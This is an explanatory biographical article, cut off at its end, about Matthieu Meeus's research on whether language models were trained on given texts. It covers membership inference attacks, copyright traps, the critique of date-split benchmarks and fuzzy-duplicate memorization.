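# Matthieu Meeus: career and research on the training data of language models

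## Education, jobs, doctoral work and collaborators

Matthieu Meeus is a Belgian computer scientist who has done his doctoral research at Imperial College London. He studies the training data of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM learns to write by predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The companies behind the best-known models rarely list the texts they used. Meeus studies whether an outsider can still tell if a finished model was trained on a particular book, article or personal record.

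Part of Meeus's work concerns data sets rather than models. Organisations that hold sensitive records sometimes release artificial ones instead, assuming that these won't reveal anything private about real people. Meeus tests how much an attacker can still learn from the artificial records about the people whose data was used to generate them.

### Education and early jobs

Meeus studied mechanical engineering for his BSc at KU Leuven in Belgium. According to the AI Security and Privacy Lab's profile *Matthieu Meeus*, he then took an MEng in energy technology at the University of California, Berkeley, with projects on vertical-axis wind turbines and charging strategies for electric vehicles. Living in the Bay Area got him interested in data science, and he moved to Harvard for an MSc in computational science and engineering. There he assisted in research on solving partial differential equations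 with neural networks. He also spent a summer at Tesla in Palo Alto as an energy optimization intern, working on when a home battery should charge and discharge.

After Harvard he worked as a data scientist at the consultancy McKinsey & Company in New York. His team, People Analytics and Measurement, did internal research, so he built predictive models mainly from the firm's own data, along with some language-processing tools. The lab gives no dates for these years, but according to its *Team* page he spent four years in the United States, two in graduate study and two at McKinsey. He began his PhD at Imperial in October 2022, so if he went straight from McKinsey to London, he must have reached Berkeley around 2018.

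### The group at Imperial

Meeus joined what was then called the Computational Privacy Group. Its head, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, received his PhD from MIT in 2015, has advised the European Commission on AI and data protection, and is now a full professor at Imperial. The group became the AI Security and Privacy Lab on 17 November 2025, explaining that the new name better fits its current research on modern AI systems and that its mission has not changed.

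The group's work shares a method, which the lab describes as "an adversarial perspective". The researchers test a system's promise of privacy by taking the attacker's side. They write down what the attacker may know, build the best attack they can and count how often it succeeds. A successful attack refutes the promise, but a failed one proves much less because a better attacker may come along, so this kind of audit can only establish a minimum level of risk.

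The group had this habit before Meeus joined. In 2019 its members attacked Diffix, a commercial product that protected databases by adding noise to its answers, and used the noise to infer private facts about people. Shubham Jain, Ana-Maria Cretu and de Montjoye later attacked client-side scanning, in which software on a phone checks pictures against a list of illegal ones. According to the AI Security and Privacy Lab's *News* page, they could alter more than 99.9% of images so that the scanner missed them while the content stayed intact. Meeus has mostly applied the same approach to language models and synthetic data.

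### How to test whether a model has seen a text

Meeus's main tool is the membership inference attack, a method for inferring whether a given text was in a model's training data.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually comes next in real text gets a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens the model learns grammar, facts and style. It may also retain specific passages from its training text, which researchers call memorization. A model that continues a private person's name with that person's phone number has very probably memorized a document, whereas continuing "once upon a" with "time" only requires having learned English.

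The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Take a four-token text whose tokens got probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the formula gives the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been picking among four equally likely tokens at every step. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

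The simplest membership inference attack computes a text's perplexity and guesses "member" (in the training data) if it is low and "non-member" if it is high. But a cliché has low perplexity in any decent model, whether or not the model trained on that exact copy. Stronger attacks therefore correct for how predictable the text is in general, often with reference models, which the tester trains for comparison. In *The Canary's Echo*, for instance, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) divided the probability that the target model gives a text by the average probability that a few reference models give it. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the target trained on the text. This works better than raw perplexity but takes far more work, because the tester has to train the reference models on data similar to the target's.

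Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a data set, is worth studying for two reasons. The first is that the answer can be sensitive, since learning that someone's record was in a data set of cancer patients reveals their diagnosis. The second, which Meeus and colleagues give, is that a system that withstands membership inference also withstands more damaging attacks, such as those that reconstruct the data.

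Researchers mostly compare attacks by their AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member. Suppose a test gives three members the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-members 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The member at 0.9 outscores all three non-members, and the other two members each outscore two. The test therefore ranks seven of the nine possible pairs of a member and a non-member correctly, for an AUC of 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.0.

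AUC averages over everyone, so it can hide how well an attack works when false accusations must be rare. In the example, avoiding all false accusations requires a threshold above 0.8, which catches only one member out of three. Many papers therefore also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members an attack catches while wrongly flagging, say, 1% of non-members.

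### Collaborators

De Montjoye co-authored every paper that the AI Security and Privacy Lab lists under Meeus's name. The other co-authors change with the subject, as the publication list on the lab's *Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye* page shows.

Meeus's first papers, in 2023, were about personal data rather than language models. He wrote two on synthetic data with Cretu and Florent Guépin, a theoretical computer scientist by training. One, which the International AI Safety Report 2025 cited, was about finding the records that a synthetic release exposes most. The other dropped the assumption, common in earlier attacks, that the attacker has real data similar to the private set. Meeus later co-authored a paper led by Guépin on how to evaluate membership inference attacks. In July 2023, he published a critical comment with Jain in *Nature Medicine* on a "digital mask" for patients' privacy.

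Jain and Marek Rei, an associate professor in Imperial's Department of Computing, also worked on the first language-model project, which tested whether a model had been trained on a whole document such as a book. Both joined Meeus again for a critical review of membership inference on LLMs, which won a best paper award in 2025 at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning. Imperial College London's *Cyber security research continues to excel at Imperial* identifies Rei as the collaborator from outside the group.

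Meeus's most regular collaborator on language models has been Igor Shilov, who finished his undergraduate degree in 2013 and worked as a software engineer, most recently at Meta AI, before starting a PhD in the same lab. Together they developed copyright traps, made-up sequences that an author hides in a work to detect later whether a model trained on it. They then studied how models memorize passages that recur in slightly different wording, and co-led the resulting paper in *Nature Communications*, as Ntumba (2026) reported in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*. Both also sat on the programme committee of the first workshop on LLM memorization, which Lesci helped to organise at the 2025 ACL conference.

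Manuel Faysse worked with them on the copyright traps and on the review. He was the first author of the paper that introduced CroissantLLM, a French-English language model. Meeus's profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists him as a member of the CroissantLLM organisation. The connection was of practical use because a trap has to be in the data before training starts.

### Work with Microsoft

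Meeus is the first author of *The Canary's Echo*, a paper on what LLM-written synthetic text reveals about its source data, with both Microsoft and Imperial as affiliations. Nobody else from de Montjoye's lab took part. Lukas Wutschitz, Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and Shruti Tople were at Microsoft, and Reza Shokri was at Microsoft and the National University of Singapore. Meeus was probably a research intern at Microsoft, since that is how doctoral students usually acquire a company affiliation, but his role is not described in the paper, in the slides he and his colleagues prepared for the ICML conference in 2025, or on Microsoft's page for the paper. His lab biography mentions only one internship, at Tesla.

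A second paper with industry researchers is even weaker evidence. ML Anthology's *Meeus, Matthieu* page lists him as tenth of fifteen authors on a NeurIPS 2025 paper about strong membership inference attacks. The first author, Jamie Hayes, works at Google DeepMind, and Shilov and de Montjoye are also authors. Large collaborations like this often span institutions, and nothing about this one suggests that Meeus worked at Google.

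### ChocoLlama

In a project separate from his privacy work, Meeus helped adapt two of Meta's openly available models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, to Dutch. *ChocoLlama* described the work in December 2024. Anthony Rathé, of the company Cavell, shared the lead with Meeus. The other authors were François Remy, Pieter Delobelle, Jens-Joris Decorte and Thomas Demeester, most of them with ties to Ghent University. The Flemish supercomputing centre provided about 40,000 hours of GPU time, according to the model's page on Hugging Face. The Belgian business newspaper *De Tijd* covered the result.

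The team collected 104 gigabytes of Dutch text, or 32 billion Llama-2 tokens. Most of it was web text, and the rest was film subtitles, Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books, job advertisements and Belgian legal documents. They then continued training Llama-2 with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a model's large weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, but a correction of rank 8, which the team used, has only 65,536. They also fully trained the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, so they updated just under 8% of Llama-2's parameters in total.

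In a second version, they also replaced Llama-2's mostly English tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, with a Dutch one, so the same text took 29.4% fewer tokens. A model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step, which makes comparing raw perplexities misleading. The team therefore rescaled them by the token counts first.

The adaptation improved Llama-2's Dutch. Average accuracy on Dutch translations of standard multiple-choice tests rose from 0.40 to 0.41 with the old tokenizer and to 0.45 with the new one. The gain was larger in conversation. When GPT-4o judged answers to 56 Dutch prompts, it preferred the adapted chat model with the old tokenizer to Meta's chat model in 78% of cases, partly because Meta's mostly answered in English.

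Then Meta released Llama-3, which beat the adapted Llama-2 models at Dutch without any adaptation. The team adapted Llama-3 in the same way and gained little. The chat version's score on the multiple-choice tests rose from 0.51 to 0.53, but in the side-by-side comparison, which the team trusted more, Meta's original won 48% of the prompts and theirs won 16%, with the rest ties. Meeus and colleagues attributed most of this to Meta's better instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to hold a conversation. They also thought that Llama-3's 15 trillion training tokens probably already contained most of their Dutch text. They could not confirm this because Meta had not published the training set. Meeus's doctoral research tries to establish whether a released model was trained on a given text.

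### Present position

Meeus was still a doctoral student according to the latest dated evidence. Ntumba described him as one in Imperial's account of the *Nature Communications* paper, which appeared on 29 January 2026. The AI Security and Privacy Lab listed him among its PhD students in July 2026 and still described him as one on his page in August, nearly four years after he started. In September 2026 he was not on the lab's *Alumni* page, which already listed Guépin (2025), Jain and Cretu (both 2023). None of these pages mentions a thesis defence or a new job. Alumni lists can be months out of date, so his absence is only weak evidence that he was still at the lab that autumn.

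## Tests on released models, and his later critique of them

In October 2023, Meeus and three co-authors published a test that seemed to detect whether a language model had been trained on a given book. Eight months later, Meeus and a partly different team showed that a program with no access to the model could do as well or better, which greatly weakened the evidence that the original test worked.

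### The 2023 test

In *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023), Meeus, Jain and colleagues tested whether whole documents were in a language model's training data, while most attacks at the time tested short passages. They chose whole documents because a copyright dispute is usually about a whole work. Authors were then suing Meta over Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000 pirated books.

The team first needed documents that it knew to be members or non-members. Members were easy to find, because most developers train on the same public sources. For non-members, the team took texts from those sources that had appeared too late for the model to have trained on them. This is post-hoc evaluation, in which researchers attack a released model using members and non-members collected after its release.

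The target was OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA model. The training set is public, so the team could check its own labels. The books came from Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of mostly out-of-copyright works. Members came from a collection of 28,752 Gutenberg books in the training set, and non-members from 9,542 books added to the library after February 2019, too late for that collection. Prose from the 1700s reads differently from prose from the 1900s, so the team kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910, which gave the two groups nearly the same spread of publication years. The team also tested scientific papers from the preprint site arXiv. The training data for these stopped at the end of February 2023, so the non-members were papers from March onward. The team sampled 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members each for books and papers.

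The method has four steps. First, the tester cuts the document into windows of 128 tokens, runs them through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. (Longer windows made little difference.)

Second, the tester corrects for rare words, which get low probabilities from any model. The best-performing correction was

$$s(t) = \frac{1-\left(p_{\max}-p(t)\right)}{f(t)}$$

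where $p(t)$ is the probability of the actual token, $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability that the model gave to any token at that position, and $f(t)$ is the token's share of all tokens in a reference set of documents. At one point in *The Brothers Karamazov* the next word is "rumors". OpenLLaMA gave it 0.088, and gave its top candidate 0.183, so the numerator is 0.905. If "rumors" made up one token in 100,000, its score would be 90,500. A word that made up one token in twenty would score only 18.1 with the same probabilities.

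Third, the tester takes the negative logarithm of every score, sorts the results into 1,000 bins of equal width, and uses the share of tokens in each bin to represent the document. Fourth, the tester trains a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 1,600 labelled documents to tell members from non-members. The team tested it on the remaining 400 and repeated this five times with different splits.

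The AUC was 0.856 for books and 0.678 for papers. At a threshold that misclassified only 1% of non-members as members, the test identified 18.75% of the member books and 5.9% of the member papers. Existing passage-level attacks, which the team extended to whole documents, reached AUCs of at most 0.56 for books and 0.57 for papers. The 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA gave the same AUCs as the 7-billion-parameter version, 0.86 and 0.68, and Meeus and his co-authors concluded that even smaller models were at risk. In their slides for the USENIX Security conference in August 2024, they suggested that fairness researchers and authors could use such a test to audit models, and that it might be relevant to whether "fair use" covers training.

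### A classifier that never consults the model

*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), which later won the award at SaTML, scrutinized this way of testing attacks. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a critical review, and the paper's full title describes membership inference attacks on LLMs as "rushing nowhere".

Its main tool is a random forest that uses each document's word counts to predict whether the document is a member, counting only words that occur in at least 5% of the training documents. The classifier never queries the language model, so it can't detect memorization. If members and non-members differed only in membership, its AUC would be about 0.5.

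| Data set | Some of the most telling words | AUC from word counts alone | AUC of the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia articles on events) | "2014", "2022", "2023" | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| BookMIA (copyrighted books) | "didn", "wasn", "upon" | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Project Gutenberg books | "gutenberg", "ebook", "online" | 0.997 | 0.86 |
| arXiv papers | "2007", "2010", "prove" | 0.69 | 0.68 |

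Weijia Shi and colleagues built the first two data sets at about the same time as Meeus built the other two. Two newer collections did somewhat better. Word counts reached 0.60 on paper abstracts, which rarely mention years, and 0.61 on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

The cause is distribution shift, a systematic difference between members and non-members that makes it possible to tell them apart without the model. WikiMIA is an extreme case, because an article that mentions 2023 can hardly be from before 2023. The Gutenberg books are more instructive, since Meeus had tried to prevent the problem there by matching publication years. But Gutenberg files open and close with stock phrases, such as "This ebook was transcribed", whose wording has changed over the years. When the reviewers cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC fell only to 0.89, still above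 that of the 2023 attack. Books that went online later contained fewer old spellings like "mediæval" and fewer racist terms, even though they were from the same decades.

The shift can also cause errors in an attack that uses only the model's probabilities, because low perplexity can reflect the date of a text rather than its presence in the training data. A model with training data up to 2022 will predict a news report from 2021 better than one from 2024, even if it trained on neither, because its training data covers the names and events in the older report.

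The 2023 method was probably also vulnerable in a more direct way. Correcting for rare words raised its AUC on books from 0.57 to 0.86. But whenever the model's top candidate is the actual token, the numerator in the formula is 1, and the score depends only on how common the token is. A 1,000-bin histogram of such scores is close to a word count. This would also explain why model size made no difference, although earlier research had found that larger models memorize more.

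Meeus and his co-authors revised the 2023 paper in July 2024, weeks after the critique came out. They added a footnote saying that the results were "technically correct" but that the high performance "might not be due to LLM memorization" and could come from a distribution shift instead. They kept the abstract's claim that "accurate document-level membership can be inferred". The review is blunter and includes the 2023 paper among the studies whose high scores Meeus and colleagues could not attribute to memorization alone.

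The reviewers counted at least ten new attacks that researchers had by then tested on post-hoc data, most of them in 2024 and each presented as better than the last. Other researchers had used the same data to judge whether a model had "unlearned" a text or whether watermarks protect privacy, where an error could make an unsafe method look safe.

### Texts from either side of the cutoff

For models whose developers set aside no random test data, the review proposes a method from economics called regression discontinuity design. Suppose a government pays a benefit to households that earn less than £20,000. To measure its effect, economists compare households just below the threshold with households just above it. A household on £19,900 is much like one on £20,100, so if they later fare differently, the benefit is the likely reason. Comparing everyone who gets the benefit with everyone who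 doesn't would mostly mean comparing poor households with rich ones. For a language model, the threshold is the date on which the developer stopped collecting training data.

For OpenLLaMA, the cutoff for arXiv papers in the training data is the end of February 2023. A physics paper from 27 February and another from 2 March cite much the same literature and follow the same trends, but only the February paper is in the training data. If the model predicts February papers better than March papers over a large sample, memorization is the most plausible explanation. In the 2023 study, by contrast, the papers from the training data came from arXiv's whole history.

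Meeus and colleagues sampled from 13,155 papers from February and 16,213 from March. The narrower window removed most of the shift, and the AUC of the word-count classifier fell from 0.69 to 0.53. The attacks also scored lower. Seven passage-level attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on single passages and no better on whole papers. Four variants of Meeus's document-level method scored between 0.51 and 0.52 against the same OpenLLaMA model on which the method had previously reached 0.68.

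This is the most direct evidence against the 2023 result for papers. The retest used only the first 5,000 words of each paper, which may have weakened the method, since it had worked better on longer excerpts of books, but that hardly explains a fall to the level of guessing. There was no such retest for books. Word counts are enough to explain the 0.86, but this doesn't prove that memorization contributed nothing.

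The remedy has limits, most of which the reviewers spelled out. The tester has to know the cutoff date, which many developers don't disclose and which may be well before the model's release. The tester also needs enough texts dated close to the cutoff. News articles are plentiful, and more than 10,000 papers appear on arXiv every month, but a tester interested in crime novels would soon run out of them. A word-count AUC near 0.5 only rules out differences that word counts can detect, and a better classifier might find others. A text from after the cutoff may also quote, or nearly repeat, something in the training data.

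A score near 0.5 also doesn't rule out that a stronger attack would do better. Attacks that use reference models do perform better on language models, but Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, including Meeus, found in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) that the AUC of these attacks stays below 0.7 in practical settings.

### Other researchers, and what counts as a non-member

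Other researchers also noticed the problem, some of them before Meeus. In February 2024, Duan, Suri and colleagues warned in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that dates might explain the high scores, and observed that attacks did better the further apart in time members and non-members were. In the same week as Meeus's team, Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr released their own word-count study, which they called a "blind" baseline.

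Later work has mostly accepted the criticism. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) wrote that when attacks on LLMs seem to work, it is usually because the experiment was badly designed. Wang, Wang and colleagues built a new benchmark, in *CheckMIABench*, because subtle shifts had undermined the older ones. Neither paper defends the date-split data sets.

The obvious alternative is a random split. The developers of a few open models published both their training data and a randomly chosen test portion that was left out of training. The Pile, a large public text collection used to train the Pythia models, has such a split, and the word-count classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on it. However, the test portion overlaps with the training data. Duan and colleagues found that on average 32.5% of the seven-word sequences (7-grams) in the Wikipedia test articles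 also occur in the training data, as do 76.9% of those in the GitHub code. Calling a text a non-member doesn't mean much if the model has trained on most of its 7-grams in other texts.

They therefore filtered out the non-members with the most overlap and released the result as a benchmark called MIMIR. The lenient version drops texts that share more than 80% of their 13-grams with the training data, and the strict version drops those that share more than 20% of their 7-grams. But a filter can bring back the shift that the random split had removed, because the non-members that survive a strict filter are unusual and therefore easy to identify. Meeus and colleagues found that using word counts to separate members from non-members in the strict version scored 0.73 for arXiv papers, 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for GitHub. On the lenient version the scores stayed close to 0.5, except for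 GitHub at 0.68. The team then ran eleven attacks on a Pythia model using the lenient version without GitHub, and none scored above 0.54.

CAMIA, the "context-aware membership inference attack", shows how much depends on this choice. Hongyan Chang developed it as an intern at the browser company Brave, and Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues presented it at the EMNLP conference in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025). A good prediction is stronger evidence that a text was in the training data at some points in the text than at others. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* gives the example of "Potter". Any model can predict the word after several sentences about Harry Potter, but after "Harry" alone the model has to rely much more on what it memorized. CAMIA follows the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, from token to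 token and records how high it is near the beginning, how fast it falls and how erratic it is. It also gives the model the same text twice, because repetition improves the model's predictions more when the text is unfamiliar. It then compares each signal with its values on known non-members and combines the results.

Chang and colleagues rejected WikiMIA, noting that a blind baseline gets an AUC of 98.7% there, and used MIMIR. Their headline result is for arXiv papers and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1%, CAMIA raised the share of members caught from 20.11% to 32%. In their preprint, Chang and colleagues (2024) had reported almost the same improvement on the strict version of MIMIR, so the headline probably rests on that version too. The preprint also has results for looser filters:

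| Non-members removed (arXiv papers, Pythia 2.8B) | AUC from word counts | AUC of CAMIA | Members caught by CAMIA at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20% shared 7-grams | 0.73 | 0.81 | 24–33% |
| Over 20% shared 13-grams | 0.50 | 0.56–0.57 | 3–4% |
| Over 80% shared 13-grams | 0.49 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.4–1.3% |

The ranges cover two ways of combining the signals. With the loosest filter, CAMIA does no better than guessing, which would catch 1% of members. Chang and colleagues attribute the decline to overlap, because the model has already seen parts of many non-members. That explanation is reasonable, and the middle row gives it some support, since CAMIA still catches a few more members than chance there even though word counts are useless. On the strict version, their word-count classifier also caught no members at 1% false positives, so it doesn't explain CAMIA's 33%. But beating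 one blind classifier is weak evidence of memorization, because a better one might close the gap, and the strict filter selects unusual text that a model predicts badly whether or not it has seen it. CAMIA probably does improve on earlier attacks, but its catch rate on the same model and the same kind of paper ranges from about 1% to 33% depending on which non-members the tester keeps.

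## Experiments with planted text and retrained models

Anyone who tests a released model has to find suitable non-members after training. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by randomly choosing which texts go into the training data before the model is trained. Three of Meeus's main studies use this approach.

### Random assignment

Suppose a researcher writes 200 short passages by the same method and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. The two groups will differ a little by luck, but not systematically in date, topic or spelling, so a word-count classifier like the one that undermined Meeus's 2023 test would score about 0.5, no better than chance. If the finished model predicts the included passages better than the excluded ones, by more than luck allows, it must be because it trained on them. Medical trials assign patients to treatments at random for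 the same reason.

Random selection also lets researchers study one property of a text at a time. In natural text, properties vary together. For instance, a sentence that appears 1,000 times in a collection may be a publisher's footer. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found that passages repeated more often in The Pile tend to be more predictable, so comparing its frequent passages with its rare ones also means comparing predictable text with surprising text.

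The drawback of random assignment is that researchers have to train a model or find a developer who will plant the text. They can't use it to determine whether a model already on the market was trained on a particular novel, unless the novelist planted text beforehand.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers have long drawn streets that don't exist, and dictionary editors have made up entries, to catch rivals who copied their work. Anyone can see a fake street on a rival's map, but a language model blends its sources, so detecting a trap in its training data takes a membership inference attack.

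Meeus and his co-authors generated their traps with Llama-2, starting from an empty prompt and drawing each token from the 50 most likely. They varied the temperature, a setting that produces stranger text when raised. They sorted the results by length (25, 50 or 100 tokens) and into ten bands of perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, up to about 100. They inserted each trap into one Project Gutenberg book 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, at random points between words. In other books, they repeated an excerpt from that book 100 times. In total, 7,500 books contained traps. The team generated more traps in the same way and kept them out of training to serve as non-members.

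The books went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that Faysse's team was training from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. The books with traps made up less than 0.04% of those tokens. Training included two passes through those books.

The team first checked whether existing tests could detect ordinary books. They drew two random sets of 500 books without traps and put only one set into the training data. Meeus's 2023 method had an AUC of 0.513, and a method by Shi and colleagues, which looks at the least likely tokens in a text, had 0.524. Both had scored above 0.85 in their original evaluations. Meeus and colleagues concluded that a small model trained on so much text memorizes little. The critique that Meeus co-wrote later that year suggests another explanation, that the random split removed the distribution shift behind the earlier scores. The model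 and the split both changed, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations, but it is still the closest to a fair retest of the 2023 method on books.

For the traps, the best attack divided CroissantLLM's loss on a trap by Llama-2's loss on the same trap, to correct for how predictable the text was. Its AUC depended on the length of the trap and the number of copies:

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
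|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

A 50-token trap was practically undetectable even when repeated 100 times, which surprised the team because earlier research had tied memorization closely to repetition. They wondered if the model had failed to learn the traps because they were noise unrelated to the book. But excerpts of the same length from the book itself, also repeated 100 times, were no easier to detect (0.49).

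Among the longest and most repeated traps, the less predictable ones were easier to detect. The AUC was about 0.65 for the most predictable traps and about 0.8 for the least predictable, probably because training changes a model's parameters more on text it predicts poorly. The AUC was still rising when training ended.

### Whether an author could use a trap

An AUC of 0.75 is weak evidence about a single book. To make a credible accusation, an author might require a score that only 1% of unused traps would reach. If the scores of used and unused traps follow bell curves of equal width, only about one used trap in twelve would reach it. A newspaper with many articles could average the scores of 20 independent traps, which on the same assumption would raise the chance of detection to about 97%.

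Traps also take up a lot of space. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap come to 100,000 tokens, and the average book in the experiment had 98,000, so adding the traps would about double a book's length with nonsense text. Meeus and colleagues acknowledged that this may be impractical for book authors and suggested that online publishers hide traps in the code of their web pages. They put one in an invisible page element and confirmed that the web crawler Apache Nutch retrieved it. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, uses the same crawler.

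The developer may then delete the copies through deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training. Deduplication usually applies to whole documents, which would leave the traps in place. Some developers also remove any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, which would delete a repeated 100-token trap. In 2024, the team expected this practice to remain uncommon because it is expensive and can remove useful text. But in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) wrote that common deduplication methods would "trivially" remove such traps.

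Finally, the tester needs the probability the model gave each token of the trap, but many commercial chatbots return only text. Traps therefore work much better for a large web publisher checking a downloadable model than for a novelist who suspects a closed one.

### Near-copies

If deduplication removes exact copies, an author can make every copy slightly different. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tried this in *Mosaic Memory*. They put ten versions of each 100-token trap into a book and trained CroissantLLM further on 100 such books. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90 and a single copy gave 0.59. When nine of the ten were fuzzy duplicates (copies with some tokens replaced), the AUC was 0.87 with four replacements per copy and 0.68 with 32. Four evenly spread replacements were enough to get past a filter for repeated runs of 50 tokens.

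Ten copies were enough in this experiment, whereas the earlier traps had needed 1,000, probably because the extra training covered only 8.7 million tokens rather than 3 trillion. The experiment shows how much near-copies add compared with exact copies, but not how many copies a trap would need in a full training run.

The team called the effect "mosaic memory" because the model seems to assemble a passage from overlapping pieces. The effect also matters for privacy, since developers use deduplication to stop models from memorizing personal data.

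The 2026 *Nature Communications* paper measures the effect in a way that allows comparison between models. An AUC depends on the model and on training settings such as the learning rate, so Shilov and colleagues expressed the effect of a fuzzy duplicate as a fraction of the effect of an exact one. They generated 200 canaries, artificial passages of 100 tokens, and assigned each at random to be a member or a non-member. Each member went into a book along with nine fuzzy duplicates. The team trained an existing model further on the books and measured the AUC. They then repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies to find the number, $\nu$, that gave the same AUC. The value of one fuzzy duplicate is then

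$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{9}$$

because the original passage accounts for one of the $\nu$ copies. A $\rho$ of 1 means that a fuzzy duplicate adds as much as an exact copy, and 0 means that it adds nothing. Suppose that a passage and its nine fuzzy duplicates have the same effect as 6.85 exact copies, a point between the results for six and seven. Then $\rho$ is 5.85/9, or 0.65.

The team measured $\rho$ for GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. With ten of the 100 tokens replaced, two duplicates added more than one exact copy did. With half replaced, $\rho$ was still 0.19. Models from Google, Microsoft and Meta gave similar results.

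According to the paper's headline figure, a fuzzy duplicate can count for as much as 0.8 of an exact one. Duplicates with ten tokens replaced count for less, but those with gentler edits can reach that level. When the team cut the passage into five pieces and inserted one random token between adjacent pieces, $\rho$ was 0.83. Changing the order of tokens reduced $\rho$ more, to about 0.53 when the team reversed the relative order of only 10% of token pairs.

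### Wording and meaning

Shilov and colleagues found that memorization depended much more on a passage's wording than on its meaning. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives gave a $\rho$ of 0.65, while replacing ten with random tokens, which made the text nonsense, gave 0.54. Replacing 15 tokens with plausible alternatives gave 0.52, so changing five more tokens lowered $\rho$ slightly more than making the text nonsensical did.

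They also had three language models paraphrase the canaries in full. The value of a paraphrase rose with the amount of wording it kept:

| Paraphrases by | Four-token runs shared with the original | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 8 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 0.34 |

Even the GPT-4o paraphrases added less than copies with 15 tokens replaced by random ones (0.43). Three paraphrasing models are too few to rule out a role for meaning. The team also noted that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

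A later study by other researchers complicates the result. In October 2025, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released *Hubble*, a set of open models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch with and without planted text. They planted book passages, exam questions and artificial biographies, each a randomly chosen number of times, from zero to 256. Some of the models trained on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. An attacker who knew only a person's name could still extract personal details from these models. When biographies were repeated many times, the larger model reproduced these details more accurately after training on paraphrases than on exact copies.

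Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model had retained a particular sequence of tokens, while Wei and colleagues tested whether it had retained a fact. A paraphrased biography normally keeps the birthday and email address, so these sensitive details are repeated exactly while the words around them change. Hubble's results for exam questions are closer to those of Meeus's team, since training on a paraphrased question did not enable the model to answer the original. Paraphrasing may therefore protect an author's sentences better than it protects a person's private details.

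### Deduplication and workplace chats

To see how common fuzzy duplicates are, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public training set of 627 billion tokens from which near-identical documents had already been removed. They picked 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and counted near-copies by edit distance, the fewest token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. On average, a sequence had about 4,000 fuzzy duplicates within 14 edits, a range in which $\rho$ was at least 0.6 in the experiments. It had more than 20,000 within 50 edits, though the most distant of these contribute much less to memorization. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French villages that differ only in the name and a few facts.

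Removing repeated runs of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 fuzzy duplicates within 20 edits of each sequence. A stricter filter would catch more of them but also delete more useful text.

The counts are estimates, because the team scanned only 5% of the data and scaled up. The counts are also for unusually repetitive text. The data set has over 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 copies each, but the team didn't expect a randomly chosen sequence to have many near-copies. For example, a private letter that appears online once probably has none.

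In Imperial's January 2026 press release, Meeus said people had assumed that "removing exact copies from training data prevents memorisation". He added that a model can combine fragments that "look different but share a common core". The experiments support this when that core is largely shared wording.

In the release, Ntumba describes colleagues on a confidential project who ask a chatbot to improve an email, rewrite some slides and draft talking points. A model could memorize the information across these different prompts, according to the release, but nobody measured this. The team planted near-copies of artificial passages in old books, and prompts from three colleagues would probably share far less wording. "Reworded" text can also count nearly as much as exact copies, according to the release, whereas the best paraphrases in the paper counted about a third as much. Another example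 in the release, someone who updates the same tax document every month, is much closer to the experiments. In either case, the risk arises only if the chatbot company trains on its users' chats.

### The strongest attack on ordinary text

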